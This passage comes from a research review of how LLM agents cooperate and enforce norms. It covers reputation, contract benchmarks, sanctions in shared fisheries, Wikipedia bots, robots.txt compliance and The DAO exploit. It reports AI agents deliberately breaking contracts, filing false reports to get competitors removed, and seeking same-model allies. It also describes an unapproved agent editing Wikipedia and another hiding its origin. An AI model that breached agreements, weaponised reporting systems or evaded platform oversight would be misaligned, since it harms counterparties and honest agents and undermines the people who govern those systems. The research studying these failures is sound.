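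Reputation is also harder to sustain in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that, in its model, reputation can stably sustain cooperation only if agents help when everyone in the group has a good record and stop when anyone has a bad one. If 80% of agents have good records, an agent's partner is good 80% of the time in a two-player game, but both partners are good only 64% of the time in a three-player game. This may partly explain why reputation did worse in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

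### Why more history did not help

The extended records gave agents the information the theory calls for, yet cooperation fell. Other results also ran against the theory. In further tests of basic reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation dropped from 54% to 32% when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable. Agents cooperated 49% of the time when they saw two rounds of history, but only 41% with three rounds and 42% with four.

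*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in four social dilemmas that lasted up to 500 rounds. Each agent played against copies of itself and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above. A likely explanation for the declines is that longer records contain more defections.

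Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the record's length from that of its content by keeping 80 rounds in the prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. One defection in a long record stays visible for many rounds and can provoke retaliation, which adds more defections to the record. Written reasoning often made the problem worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in one game when it answered directly, but only 7% when it had to reason first.

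These agents faced the same partners throughout, so the experiment does not directly test reputation among strangers. But the extended records in CoopEval could have had a similar effect by showing agents that others they had never met had defected. The test with invented records also suggests a security problem, because anyone who can forge a good record may be able to obtain cooperation and exploit it.

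Reputation might work better when it spreads through gossip instead of tables of past moves, as it does among the self-interested language models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that gossip in natural language can sustain cooperation when agents read each other's messages before they act. Gossip may help because it passes on a judgement, so the reader doesn't have to derive one. But a message can be false, and *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* warns that current language models tend to judge reputations too leniently.

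### Contracts in code and in natural language

A contract in CoopEval is a short list of payments, but agents in business might negotiate in ordinary language over many steps. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts compiled to code with contracts left in natural language. Its test, CT-Bench, is a board game for two players, Red and Blue.

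Both players start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. The board has seven red and seven blue squares between its two green corners. To move onto a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour as the square. Red starts with 14 red chips and two green ones, and Blue starts with 14 blue chips and two green ones. A player that finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. Otherwise it gets nothing.

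The players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but either can refuse when the time comes. Suppose Red can finish alone in six steps, which leaves it with ten chips and 70 points. Blue cannot finish unless Red pays for one step onto a red square. If Red pays, its score falls to 65 and Blue's rises from 0 to 75. Both would be better off with a deal in which Blue gave Red 10 points in return, but Blue may refuse to hand them over once Red has paid.

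The researchers tested six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes each of Llama and Qwen) and mostly paired each model with a copy of itself. They told each agent in the prompt that it was selfish and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. Both players could finish without help on 20 of the 80 boards, neither could on another 20, and only Red could on the remaining 40.

Without contracts, players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On the boards where only Red could finish alone, no model found a deal that left both players better off than if they had made no deals.

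In the contract conditions, the players negotiated for up to eight turns before the game began. There were three types of contract:

- In a chip contract in code, the players agreed who would pay for which squares. A judge model turned the agreement into a structured file, and both players had to approve it. The program then made each payment automatically, and a player that could not pay scored zero for the whole game.
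- In a chip contract in natural language, the conversation itself was the contract. The judge model reread it at every move and decided whether the other player had agreed to pay.
- In a points contract in code, each player promised the other up to 20 points from its own final score if it finished.

The table gives averages over all models, using all boards except in the last column.

| | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both finished | Both gained, on boards where only Red could finish alone |
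|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| **Points contract in code** | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| **Chip contract in natural language** | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| **Chip contract in code** | 89% | 79% | 6% |

The difference between contracts in code and contracts in natural language was largest in games where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 79% of those games with chip contracts in code, 61% without contracts, and 46% with chip contracts in natural language.

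Contracts in code and in natural language both covered about 1.3 steps per player, while each player needed two, so the players still had to make further deals during the game. Players with code contracts proposed 3.0 such deals per game, and those with language contracts proposed 1.4. When players with language contracts turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code contracts. Players with language contracts apparently treated an incomplete agreement as sufficient. A structured list of squares may make it easier to see what is missing, but the experiment did not test this.

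Mistakes by the judge do not seem to be the cause. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among 1,155 moves the judge approved, but this check would not reveal moves it wrongly refused.

Contracts in code helped most when players had to rely on promises. In another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot and didn't have to trust each other to pay later, chip contracts in code raised the joint score only from 81% to 84% of the maximum.

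### Bargaining position

On boards where only Red could finish alone, chip contracts written in code raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red had the stronger position but rarely used it. In 49% of these contracts, the two players agreed to supply chips for the same number of squares. To profit from a chip contract, Red has to get Blue to supply chips for more squares than Red does, and those squares must lie on a route Red can use. Red therefore has to plan the route and the contract together, which the models may have found difficult.

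Points are easier to bargain over, and the points contracts were much less equal. On 39% of the boards where only Red could finish alone, just one player was promised any points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, while Blue was promised none. Red was promised a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and best routes, but only 5.1 when they could not.

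A smaller experiment paired different models on boards where each player needed the other. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of its 102 promises and GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With chip contracts in code, they averaged 65.2 and 48.5, so even the model that had broken most of its promises did better under a binding contract. With points contracts, GPT-4.1 averaged only 3.9, because those contracts rewarded a player for its partner's success without forcing it to pay for the partner's steps.

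### What the benchmarks leave out

In both benchmarks, the agents are given the payoffs, every action is visible to the program, and no agent can refuse a payment that a code contract requires. CoopEval's contracts can also set a payment for every possible action, which avoids the gaps that the welfare-loss theorem relies on. If firms A and B signed such a contract for the shared service, they would still need to measure how much load each agent had caused, decide how much a delay had cost, and collect payment from a firm that might dispute the log.

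The code contracts in CT-Bench also depend on a language model to write the terms, so the players' approval is the main safeguard against mistakes. In one published negotiation, a copy of GPT-4.1 mistakenly offered a red chip for a blue square, and the other copy pointed out the error before they agreed. Checking is harder when a contract has hundreds of clauses or refers to events that neither side can observe.

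The scores also don't measure effects on anyone outside the game. A contract that helps two agents cooperate on a shared service could also help two sellers keep their prices high. Tewolde lists such collusion among the problems still to be tested, along with deception and agents that see only part of what happens.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these simplifications. Its agents negotiated supply contracts, such as for weekly catering, in which each side had private information, ingredient prices changed, and deliveries could go missing. Nothing enforced the contracts. The models tested were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are more recent than those in the other two benchmarks.

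The agents almost always reached an agreement, but none of the contracts in the main experiment included terms for what should happen if something went wrong. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that were expected to benefit both sides.

To study whether agents honour contracts, Sajja and colleagues gave models ready-made contracts and paired each model with a program that complied as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after it had received all the goods. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42%. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make the models more reliable, so most breaches were probably not accidents.

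Telling the models not to break the contract first, or reminding them that the parties would deal with each other again, reduced breaches to between about 3% and 13% of games. But the models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned much less than a program that simply kept its contracts. A principal that cares only about profit would therefore have a reason to leave out such instructions.

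## Experiments on sanctions when some agents misbehave

The experiments on contracts and mediators used ordinary models that no one had trained or told to do harm. In an open system, someone could add an agent that takes as much as it can, or one that uses the rules against its competitors. Several experiments have tested how well other agents can respond by voting, reporting such agents, paying to punish them or refusing to trade.

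### One greedy agent in a shared fishery

Many of these experiments build on GovSim, a game that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, and then the agents see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. From a full lake, the agents can catch 50 tons and the stock will recover fully, but if they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow to only 80. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the fishing ends.

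Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 or earlier on this game and two equivalent ones about a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. The researchers then let four GPT-4o agents play for three months before adding a fifth, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource then survived in 33% of runs, or five out of 15 instead of eight. That drop could be chance, but the average agent's total catch also fell by almost half. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

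The outsider in *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) did more damage. This single greedy agent emptied the fishery within two to three rounds despite social pressure. When the researchers let the agents vote on whether to return an offender's catch to the lake immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs per condition. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return of the fish was less effective.

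GovSim's growth rule may explain this. Suppose the lake is full, four agents catch 10 tons each, and the outsider catches 50. Only 10 tons remain, and they double to 20. If the others then expel the outsider, they can take only 2.5 tons each in the next month without shrinking the stock. If they instead return the outsider's 50 tons before the fish breed, 60 tons remain and the lake fills up again. Restitution therefore repairs the damage and removes the outsider's gain, while expulsion only prevents further damage.

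Some groups, those running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it. A vote works even if the offender ignores what the others say, but it requires a majority willing to act.

Restitution also requires something that the offender can give back. In the shared service, firm A cannot return computing time that its agent has already used, but the operator could deduct the excess from A's share in the next minute. This delay would matter less than in a fishery, because the service's capacity renews fully every minute, however much the agents used before.

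### False reports against competitors

The agents in the fishery could all see who had taken too much. When violations are harder to detect, a system may rely on agents to report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied what happens when some agents misuse such reports.

The experiments simulated three settings. In the first, marketing agents posted advertisements on a social media platform and competed for the votes of simulated users. In the second, chatbots competed in pairs to give the answer that users preferred. The third was a fishery adapted from GovSim. The agents in each setting were subject to written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising.

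Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents were models that the researchers had trained further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. The researchers prompted others to win at all costs and, in some of these prompts, also encouraged them to misuse the reports.

At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent permanently. On the social media platform and among the chatbots, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, though no one had trained or told them to, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the specially trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfishes protects everyone else's future catch. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed false reports there too, and most of the agents were gone within three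 rounds.

One remedy is to have a small, cheap language model check each report before the system removes anyone. This improved results in nearly every test, but an agent could still file false reports without penalty. Ye and Steinhardt also tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. Under that rule, an honest mistake or an error by the checker brings the same penalty as deliberate abuse.

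Their most consistent method keeps a running estimate of how reliable each agent's reports are:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check and *f* is the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3 = 0.67. Its first false report lowers this to 2/6 = 0.33, its second to 2/12 = 0.17, and its third to 2/21 = 0.10. It needs six valid reports to recover fully from one false report, and 18 to recover from two.

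The penalty escalates so that an agent cannot hide its false reports among accurate ones. If each false report added only 1 to the bottom of the fraction, two valid reports would offset it, so an agent could file 100 false reports out of 300 and still end with its starting score. With the escalating penalty, only nine of the 300 could be false.

When an agent reports a target, the system adds the agent's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and it runs a check when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent's reliability is high enough to trigger a check alone, but if two agents each have a reliability of 1/3, both must report the same target. If the check confirms a violation, the system removes the target. Whatever the result, it updates the reliability of everyone who reported the target and resets the suspicion score. The system never removes an agent for filing a false report, but that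 agent's later reports add less to a target's score.

The table compares the methods when the bad agents were the specially trained ones. A score of 1 means the system was no better than random removal at telling bad agents from good ones, and higher scores are better.

| | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove every reported agent** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Check reports first** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
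| **Check reports and remove false reporters** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **Weight reports by reliability, without escalation** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **Weight reports by reliability, with escalation** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating method came first or second in 11 of the 12 tests, counting those in which agents were prompted to misbehave. Removing false reporters worked best in five of the six tests where prompts encouraged agents to misuse reports, because those agents soon revealed themselves. But among the chatbots in the table, it did worse than removing agents at random. A designer who knows what kind of abuse to expect might choose to remove false reporters, but the escalating method is safer for one who doesn't.

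For agents that follow the norms, the main risk of such a system is being wrongly removed. The best method removed about half as many good agents as the original rule while catching the same share of bad ones. The operator also needs computing power for the checks. The escalating method used between 63% and 171% as much as checking every report did, and it used less in eight of the 12 tests.

Smaller differences between the methods may be due to chance. With the same settings on the social media platform, the escalating method scored 2.76 in the main test (eight runs per condition) and 3.40 in a smaller test (four runs). Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis covers a single agent that files false reports at a steady rate, but not groups that coordinate their reports or agents that adapt to their current score.

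The simulations also did not let agents escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Giving newcomers a lower starting score would remove the benefit of doing so, but it would also leave honest newcomers with little power to report abuse.

### Agents that pay to punish

At first, the agents in these simulations could file reports for free. If agents have to pay for sanctions themselves, each gains by leaving the expense to others, as in Axelrod's model of norms. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay anyway.

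Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60% and was divided equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

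Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. Those running on o1-mini, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering, contributed 5.4 tokens and chose sanctions only 28% of the time. Each of the five reasoning model versions contributed less on average than any of the four traditional models, but they differed greatly from one another. For example, o3-mini at medium reasoning effort always chose the group with sanctions and always contributed more than a quarter of its tokens.

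The cooperative models seldom punished anyone. GPT-4o agents used only rewards, whereas people in the human experiment the game was based on punished more often than they rewarded. High contributions in these groups are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents would pay to stop a determined free-rider. All the models are now old, and later experiments found that reasoning can help groups survive.

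In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) did add determined defectors. Their market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each of which could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. When one agent offered a trade, the other could take the goods without delivering its own. After 50 rounds, the researchers added four programs that always cheated, later raising the number to eight and then 16. The table shows the average benefit to honest agents under eight sets of rules, all of which allowed the agents to talk.

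| | First 50 rounds, without cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator that carries out trades** | 359 | 1,556 |
| **Severing links** | 339 | 1,352 |
| **Automatic fines and suspensions** | 318 | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | 318 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 271 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 283 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee** | 206 | 852 |
| **Punishment at the agent's own expense** | 189 | 685 |

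Agents could sever a link, which ended all trade with that partner, and could request links to others with better records. Severing a link required no fee and no one else's agreement. Ng and Shen cite an earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when agents could sever links with defectors. But severing a link protects only the agent that does it, and the defector can still look for other partners.

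The market did worst when agents could give up 1 unit of their own benefit to take 3 from another agent. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the sacrifice to others. That may explain why the option to punish did not help, but not why the market did so much worse than with communication alone. The gap appeared in the first 50 rounds, before there were any cheats to punish, so the option may have harmed relations between honest agents.

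Contracts also did worse than in CoopEval, where they raised cooperation more than any other mechanism. Here, agents rejected or ignored about 30% of proposed contracts and broke 21% of those that came due. Signing a contract took several steps, and agents made less than a quarter as many trades as with communication alone.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents and tried six versions of an attack on the mediated market. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' benefit by 13%, partly because accusations that they could not check made honest traders distrust each other. The first version raised the benefit by 14%. Each condition had only one run, so differences of this size may be due to chance, including the 12% advantage of severing links over communication alone. The 43% loss with costly punishment is less likely to be.

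### Agents that write their own rules

Agents can also decide together what counts as a violation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated fishery in which agents had to discover how their actions affected their payoffs. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, learn from successful agents, and propose and vote on a norm in ordinary language.

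The researchers used three models to test the effects of learning from others and voting on a norm, running each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds. Groups with neither option survived 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from others survived 17.6, and those that could only vote survived 27.1. Voting groups whose agents started with selfish norms averaged 38.2. Copying successful agents can spread behaviour that brings high catches now but depletes the fish later, whereas a vote gives everyone the same limit.

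These results concern agreement on a norm more than punishment. Gupta and colleagues varied punishment separately only with simple programmed agents, not the language models, and the simple agents' cooperation collapsed faster once punishment was removed. In a fishery where fish reproduced quickly, groups running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived longer than those running on any other model tested.

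Agents still have to apply a norm written in ordinary language themselves. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents wrote laws as short programs. Software tested each law on a copy of the fishery and showed voters a preview of its effects. Laws approved by a majority ran automatically every round. They could limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or remove a member. Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs per condition.

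When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not, although this difference could be chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Only 2.5% of groups that could make laws avoided starvation in that version, and none of the other groups did.

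Agents often proposed to exile a member, but across all versions they passed only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named the agent that would have to leave. When they started with a shared reserve of 100 units, they hardly ever proposed exile. With that reserve, success in the harsh version rose to 27.5%, mostly because groups shared out the reserve and kept all five members. Extended reasoning also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group did it by reducing its membership.

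Exile in this game was a way to save food, and agents could be exiled without having broken any rule. But the votes are relevant to any institution whose members must approve a sanction. In a controlled test, agents approved an exile law 8% of the time when the preview named its victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing them the full code did not eliminate the difference. Agents may therefore approve a penalty stated in general terms that they would reject if they saw whom it would affect, and an agent that wants to harm a competitor could exploit this.

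### Competition over enforcement

If an agent can get a competitor removed, fined or distrusted, enforcement becomes another way to compete. Rules that impose no penalty can also change conduct, as *House Rules* (2026) found in a market where language-model agents traded code and played in a poker tournament. Agents made an average of 12.2 purchases in three hours when they could see public reviews, and 2.5 when they could not. When buyers no longer had to pay, purchases rose to 32. Displaying each agent's model led one agent to seek an arrangement with others running the same model, though none replied. Although this happened only once, it illustrates how information meant to help agents judge each other can also help them find allies.

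Ye and Steinhardt provide the best evidence that agents will use enforcement against competitors. Their specially trained agents did so without instructions, and the result held with a second base model. But the researchers had deliberately made half the agents bad, and a platform with fewer bad agents would face fewer false reports.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that many experiments on norms tell language models in the prompt what they should care about. Such experiments cannot show what the models would treat as important without those instructions. This matters less for predicting how deployed agents will behave than for understanding the models themselves, because deployed agents are also given goals by their principals.

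No principal in these simulations lost money or customers. A real firm whose agent lost access because of a false report could appeal, sue or move to another platform, which might discourage abuse. But real profits could lead firms to invest far more in finding weaknesses than any of these researchers did. The simulations therefore do not show how common abuse would be in practice, or even whether it would be less common than in the simulations.

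The experiments also tested few ways to reverse a mistaken sanction. Ye and Steinhardt's system, for example, could only remove agents permanently. A temporary suspension would do less harm to an innocent agent and give its competitors less reason to file a false report, but it would also deter real violations less. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) argues that institutions must make sanctions understandable, proportionate and reversible, and calls for experiments that vary how agents can repair the damage after a conflict.

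## Bots, web crawlers and smart contracts in use

Programs with many owners share Wikipedia, the web and public blockchains, where real work and money are at stake. Wikipedia's editors approve editing programs in advance and block those that misbehave. Websites publish requests that crawlers can ignore. Blockchains run contracts automatically, even when the code does something its writers didn't intend. Most of these programs are far simpler than LLM agents, but their records cover years of real use.

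### Editing bots on Wikipedia

Bots do much of Wikipedia's routine upkeep, such as repairing links and undoing vandalism. The English edition's bot policy requires a bot's operator to get approval for each task. The operator describes the task and shows that other editors support it. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group usually ask for a short supervised trial before they decide. The bot must edit from its own account, which identifies the operator, and the operator must repair any damage it causes. Any administrator can block a bot that has no approval or strays from its approved task. Editors can ask for a review of an approval, and operators can appeal a refusal.

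Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, questioned how well bots work together. They measured disagreement in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years by counting reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans three times. But bots edit far more than people do, and reverts of other bots made up only about 0.2% of their edits. The equivalent figure for humans was about 8%.

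Two bots typically reverted each other about once a month, sometimes for years, and bots were more likely than people to revert in return. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this probably happened because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed this reading. They examined 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions up to the end of 2016. About 96% came from two kinds of routine work: updating redirects, which send readers from an alternative title to the right article, and maintaining links between language editions.

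In February 2009, for example, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the text that Xqbot had replaced, so it counts as a revert. But both bots were running the same code for this task and did it correctly.

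To classify the rest, Geiger and Halfaker searched for more than 60 patterns in the short summaries that bots attach to their edits, and checked random samples by hand. They concluded that at most 4% of the reverts in articles were real conflicts. Their best estimate was about 0.5%, based on cases where two bots reverted each other repeatedly on the same page, each time within 180 days.

The two studies differ partly in how they counted exchanges. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, so when two bots undid each other's edits on different pages, it looked like retaliation. Geiger and Halfaker looked for exchanges within a single page, and found that the reverted bot did not respond to about 94% of reverts.

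They also covered different periods. In 2013, a central database called Wikidata took over the links between language editions, and bots removed the old links from articles. One of them, Addbot, undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks, with the approval of the communities affected. Such mass removals increased the total number of reverts and so reduced the share that were conflicts. Tsvetkova and colleagues had traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained these links, and believed the disagreement had since ended.

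The second study's answer depends more on the researchers' judgement. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors who had worked for the foundation that runs the site, though they published their code and samples for others to check. Edit summaries can also be wrong. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, while still labelling the edits as repairs. AnomieBOT kept restoring the references, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. When editors complained, CyberBot II's operator switched it off and fixed the bug.

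A conflict between bots may last a long time only because it is too minor for anyone to notice. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote some links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. This went on for two and a half years, although the operators had no real disagreement, and ended soon after someone pointed it out.

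In every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem. This is good evidence that the community can repair failures, but weaker evidence that the approval process prevents them. Most operators wanted to improve the encyclopedia, so their bots might have avoided conflict without the approval process. Reverts between bots declined after 2013, but Wikidata had removed much of the work that caused them, and several editions were strengthening their bot rules. The edit history also leaves out bots that the approvals group rejected.

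LLM agents make these rules harder to apply because they can pass for human editors. In March 2026, an agent using the account TomWikiAssist wrote and edited articles without approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised its writing style, the agent admitted that it was an agent, and an editor blocked it. Gizmodo quotes a blog post in which the agent called the block fair because it had not applied for approval.

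The agent edited at a human pace, so a speed limit would not have caught it. Later that month, editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and hid its origin by connecting through home internet addresses. Editors also widened a ban on using language models to write new articles, as Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes. They can enforce the wider ban only when they recognise generated text or the agent identifies itself.

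### Requests to web crawlers

Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically, for example to build a search index or collect training data for AI. Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists the parts of the site crawlers should avoid. An owner might let Google's crawler visit every page but ask all others to stay out of one folder.

The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), the current standard, dates from 2022. It requests that crawlers honour the rules in a site's robots.txt file and states that these rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file is therefore a norm backed by neither regimentation (making violations impossible) nor a sanction. An ordinary server still sends a forbidden page to a crawler that requests it.

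Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers comply. They replaced the usual file on one busy university website with three stricter versions in turn, each for two weeks. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited most of them to one section of the site, and the third asked most of them to visit no pages at all. The table shows compliance for some types of crawler, giving more weight to crawlers that made more requests.

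| | Wait 30 seconds | Visit one section only | Visit no pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI assistants, which fetch pages to answer users** | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| **Collectors of AI training data** | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| **AI search crawlers** | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| **Search-optimisation crawlers** | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| **Browsers run without a display** | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| **Average over all types** | 62% | 31% | 26% |

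Compliance fell on average as the rules became stricter, but it rose for some crawlers. Under the total ban, OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler requested only robots.txt itself. Apple's crawler complied only 4% of the time, although Apple promises to respect the file.

The averages are weighted by requests, so they exaggerate how many crawlers break a total ban. Suppose one crawler obeys and makes ten requests, all for robots.txt, while another ignores the ban and requests 990 pages. Half the crawlers comply, but the weighted average is 1%. The weighted figure is more useful to an owner worried about server load.

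High compliance with the 30-second delay may also be misleading, because many crawlers were already waiting that long. Kim and colleagues therefore compared behaviour before and after each change. Apple's crawler, for example, complied with the delay 84% of the time, but this was not a significant change from before.

Because the researchers changed the rule themselves, their results are better evidence of cause than Wikipedia's edit history. But they tested each version only once, on a single site and in order of strictness, so other changes in traffic during those weeks may have affected the results. They also exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's, from the two stricter versions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the largest search engines.

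In one comparison, nine of the 34 crawlers did not request robots.txt at all while the 30-second delay was in force. On other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week. When a site tightens its rules, even crawlers that would obey them may therefore take some time to comply.

Operators also choose the names their crawlers give. Of 9,103 requests under the name Googlebot, 33 came from outside Google's network, probably from impostors. Such requests were too rare to explain most of the violations, although the university's filters may have blocked others before the researchers could count them.

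*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the major AI companies' crawlers generally obey robots.txt, while web agents often do not. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a finding of moderate compliance among AI bots. Web agents have changed quickly, so older measurements may not describe current agents well.

Site owners have become less willing to let AI crawlers in. *terms.txt* (2026) cites research on the sources of AI training data, which found that restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text from the most actively maintained sites in April 2023 and more than a quarter of it a year later. Search engines had given sites a reason to accept crawlers by sending visitors to those sites. But a 2025 Pew Research Center study found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared,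 compared with 15% when none did.

Some additions to robots.txt let site owners make more detailed requests. One of them, Content-Signal from the internet company Cloudflare, states how a crawler may use a page after fetching it. *terms.txt* notes that several similar files, including llms.txt and ai.txt, also have nothing to enforce them.

Other additions block crawlers instead of relying on them to comply. A site can refuse known crawlers by name, set puzzles for visitors, or require each visitor's computer to do some work before it gets a page. Blocking by name works best against crawlers that identify themselves honestly, which are often the ones that would have obeyed robots.txt, and it gives their operators a reason to hide those names. Other operators can change their crawlers' names and addresses or pay people to solve the puzzles.

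Digital signatures could stop a program from posing as another company's crawler. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) cites a draft standard for signed automated requests, which an IETF working group published in September 2026. A crawler would sign its requests with a secret key, and the site could check that the signature matched the name the crawler gave. But a signature does not make a crawler obey the site's rules, and a program can still send unsigned requests and pose as a person. To refuse all unsigned automated traffic, a site would need to be able to tell programs from people.

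### The DAO and the authority of code

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. On Ethereum and some others, anyone can store a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out when its coded conditions are met. In April 2016, a group launched The DAO, an investment fund that ran on such contracts. It raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, and investors were to vote on how to spend the money.

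The DAO let investors who disagreed with the majority withdraw their money. Its contract sent the money before updating its record of what it owed. If the recipient was also a program, it could respond to the payment by requesting another withdrawal before the update. If the fund owed an investor 10 units, for example, it would send 10, and because the record still showed 10, it would send another 10 at the next request. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy.

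On 17 June 2016, an attacker began using the flaw to drain the fund. According to *From Technology to Society* (2020), the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. *Blockchain* (2017) describes the community watching the theft in real time, unable to stop it. The contract's code ran exactly as written, but it was incomplete because it did not distinguish a first withdrawal from a repeat.

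The contract also kept the attacker from spending the money for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond. They debated a hard fork, a software change that creates a new version of the ledger. The new version would move the money to another contract, from which investors could recover it. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28% of the vote was in favour, and the fork went ahead. A minority kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker's withdrawals still stand.

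Supporters of the principle that "code is law" argued that the network should accept any action its rules allow. An open letter signed by the attacker also defended the withdrawals, according to *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023). People who do not trust each other can rely on a contract that no one can alter, but if a majority can reverse one transaction, it might reverse others for worse reasons. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* raises the question of what would happen if false information had misled the voters, since nobody can undo a fork.

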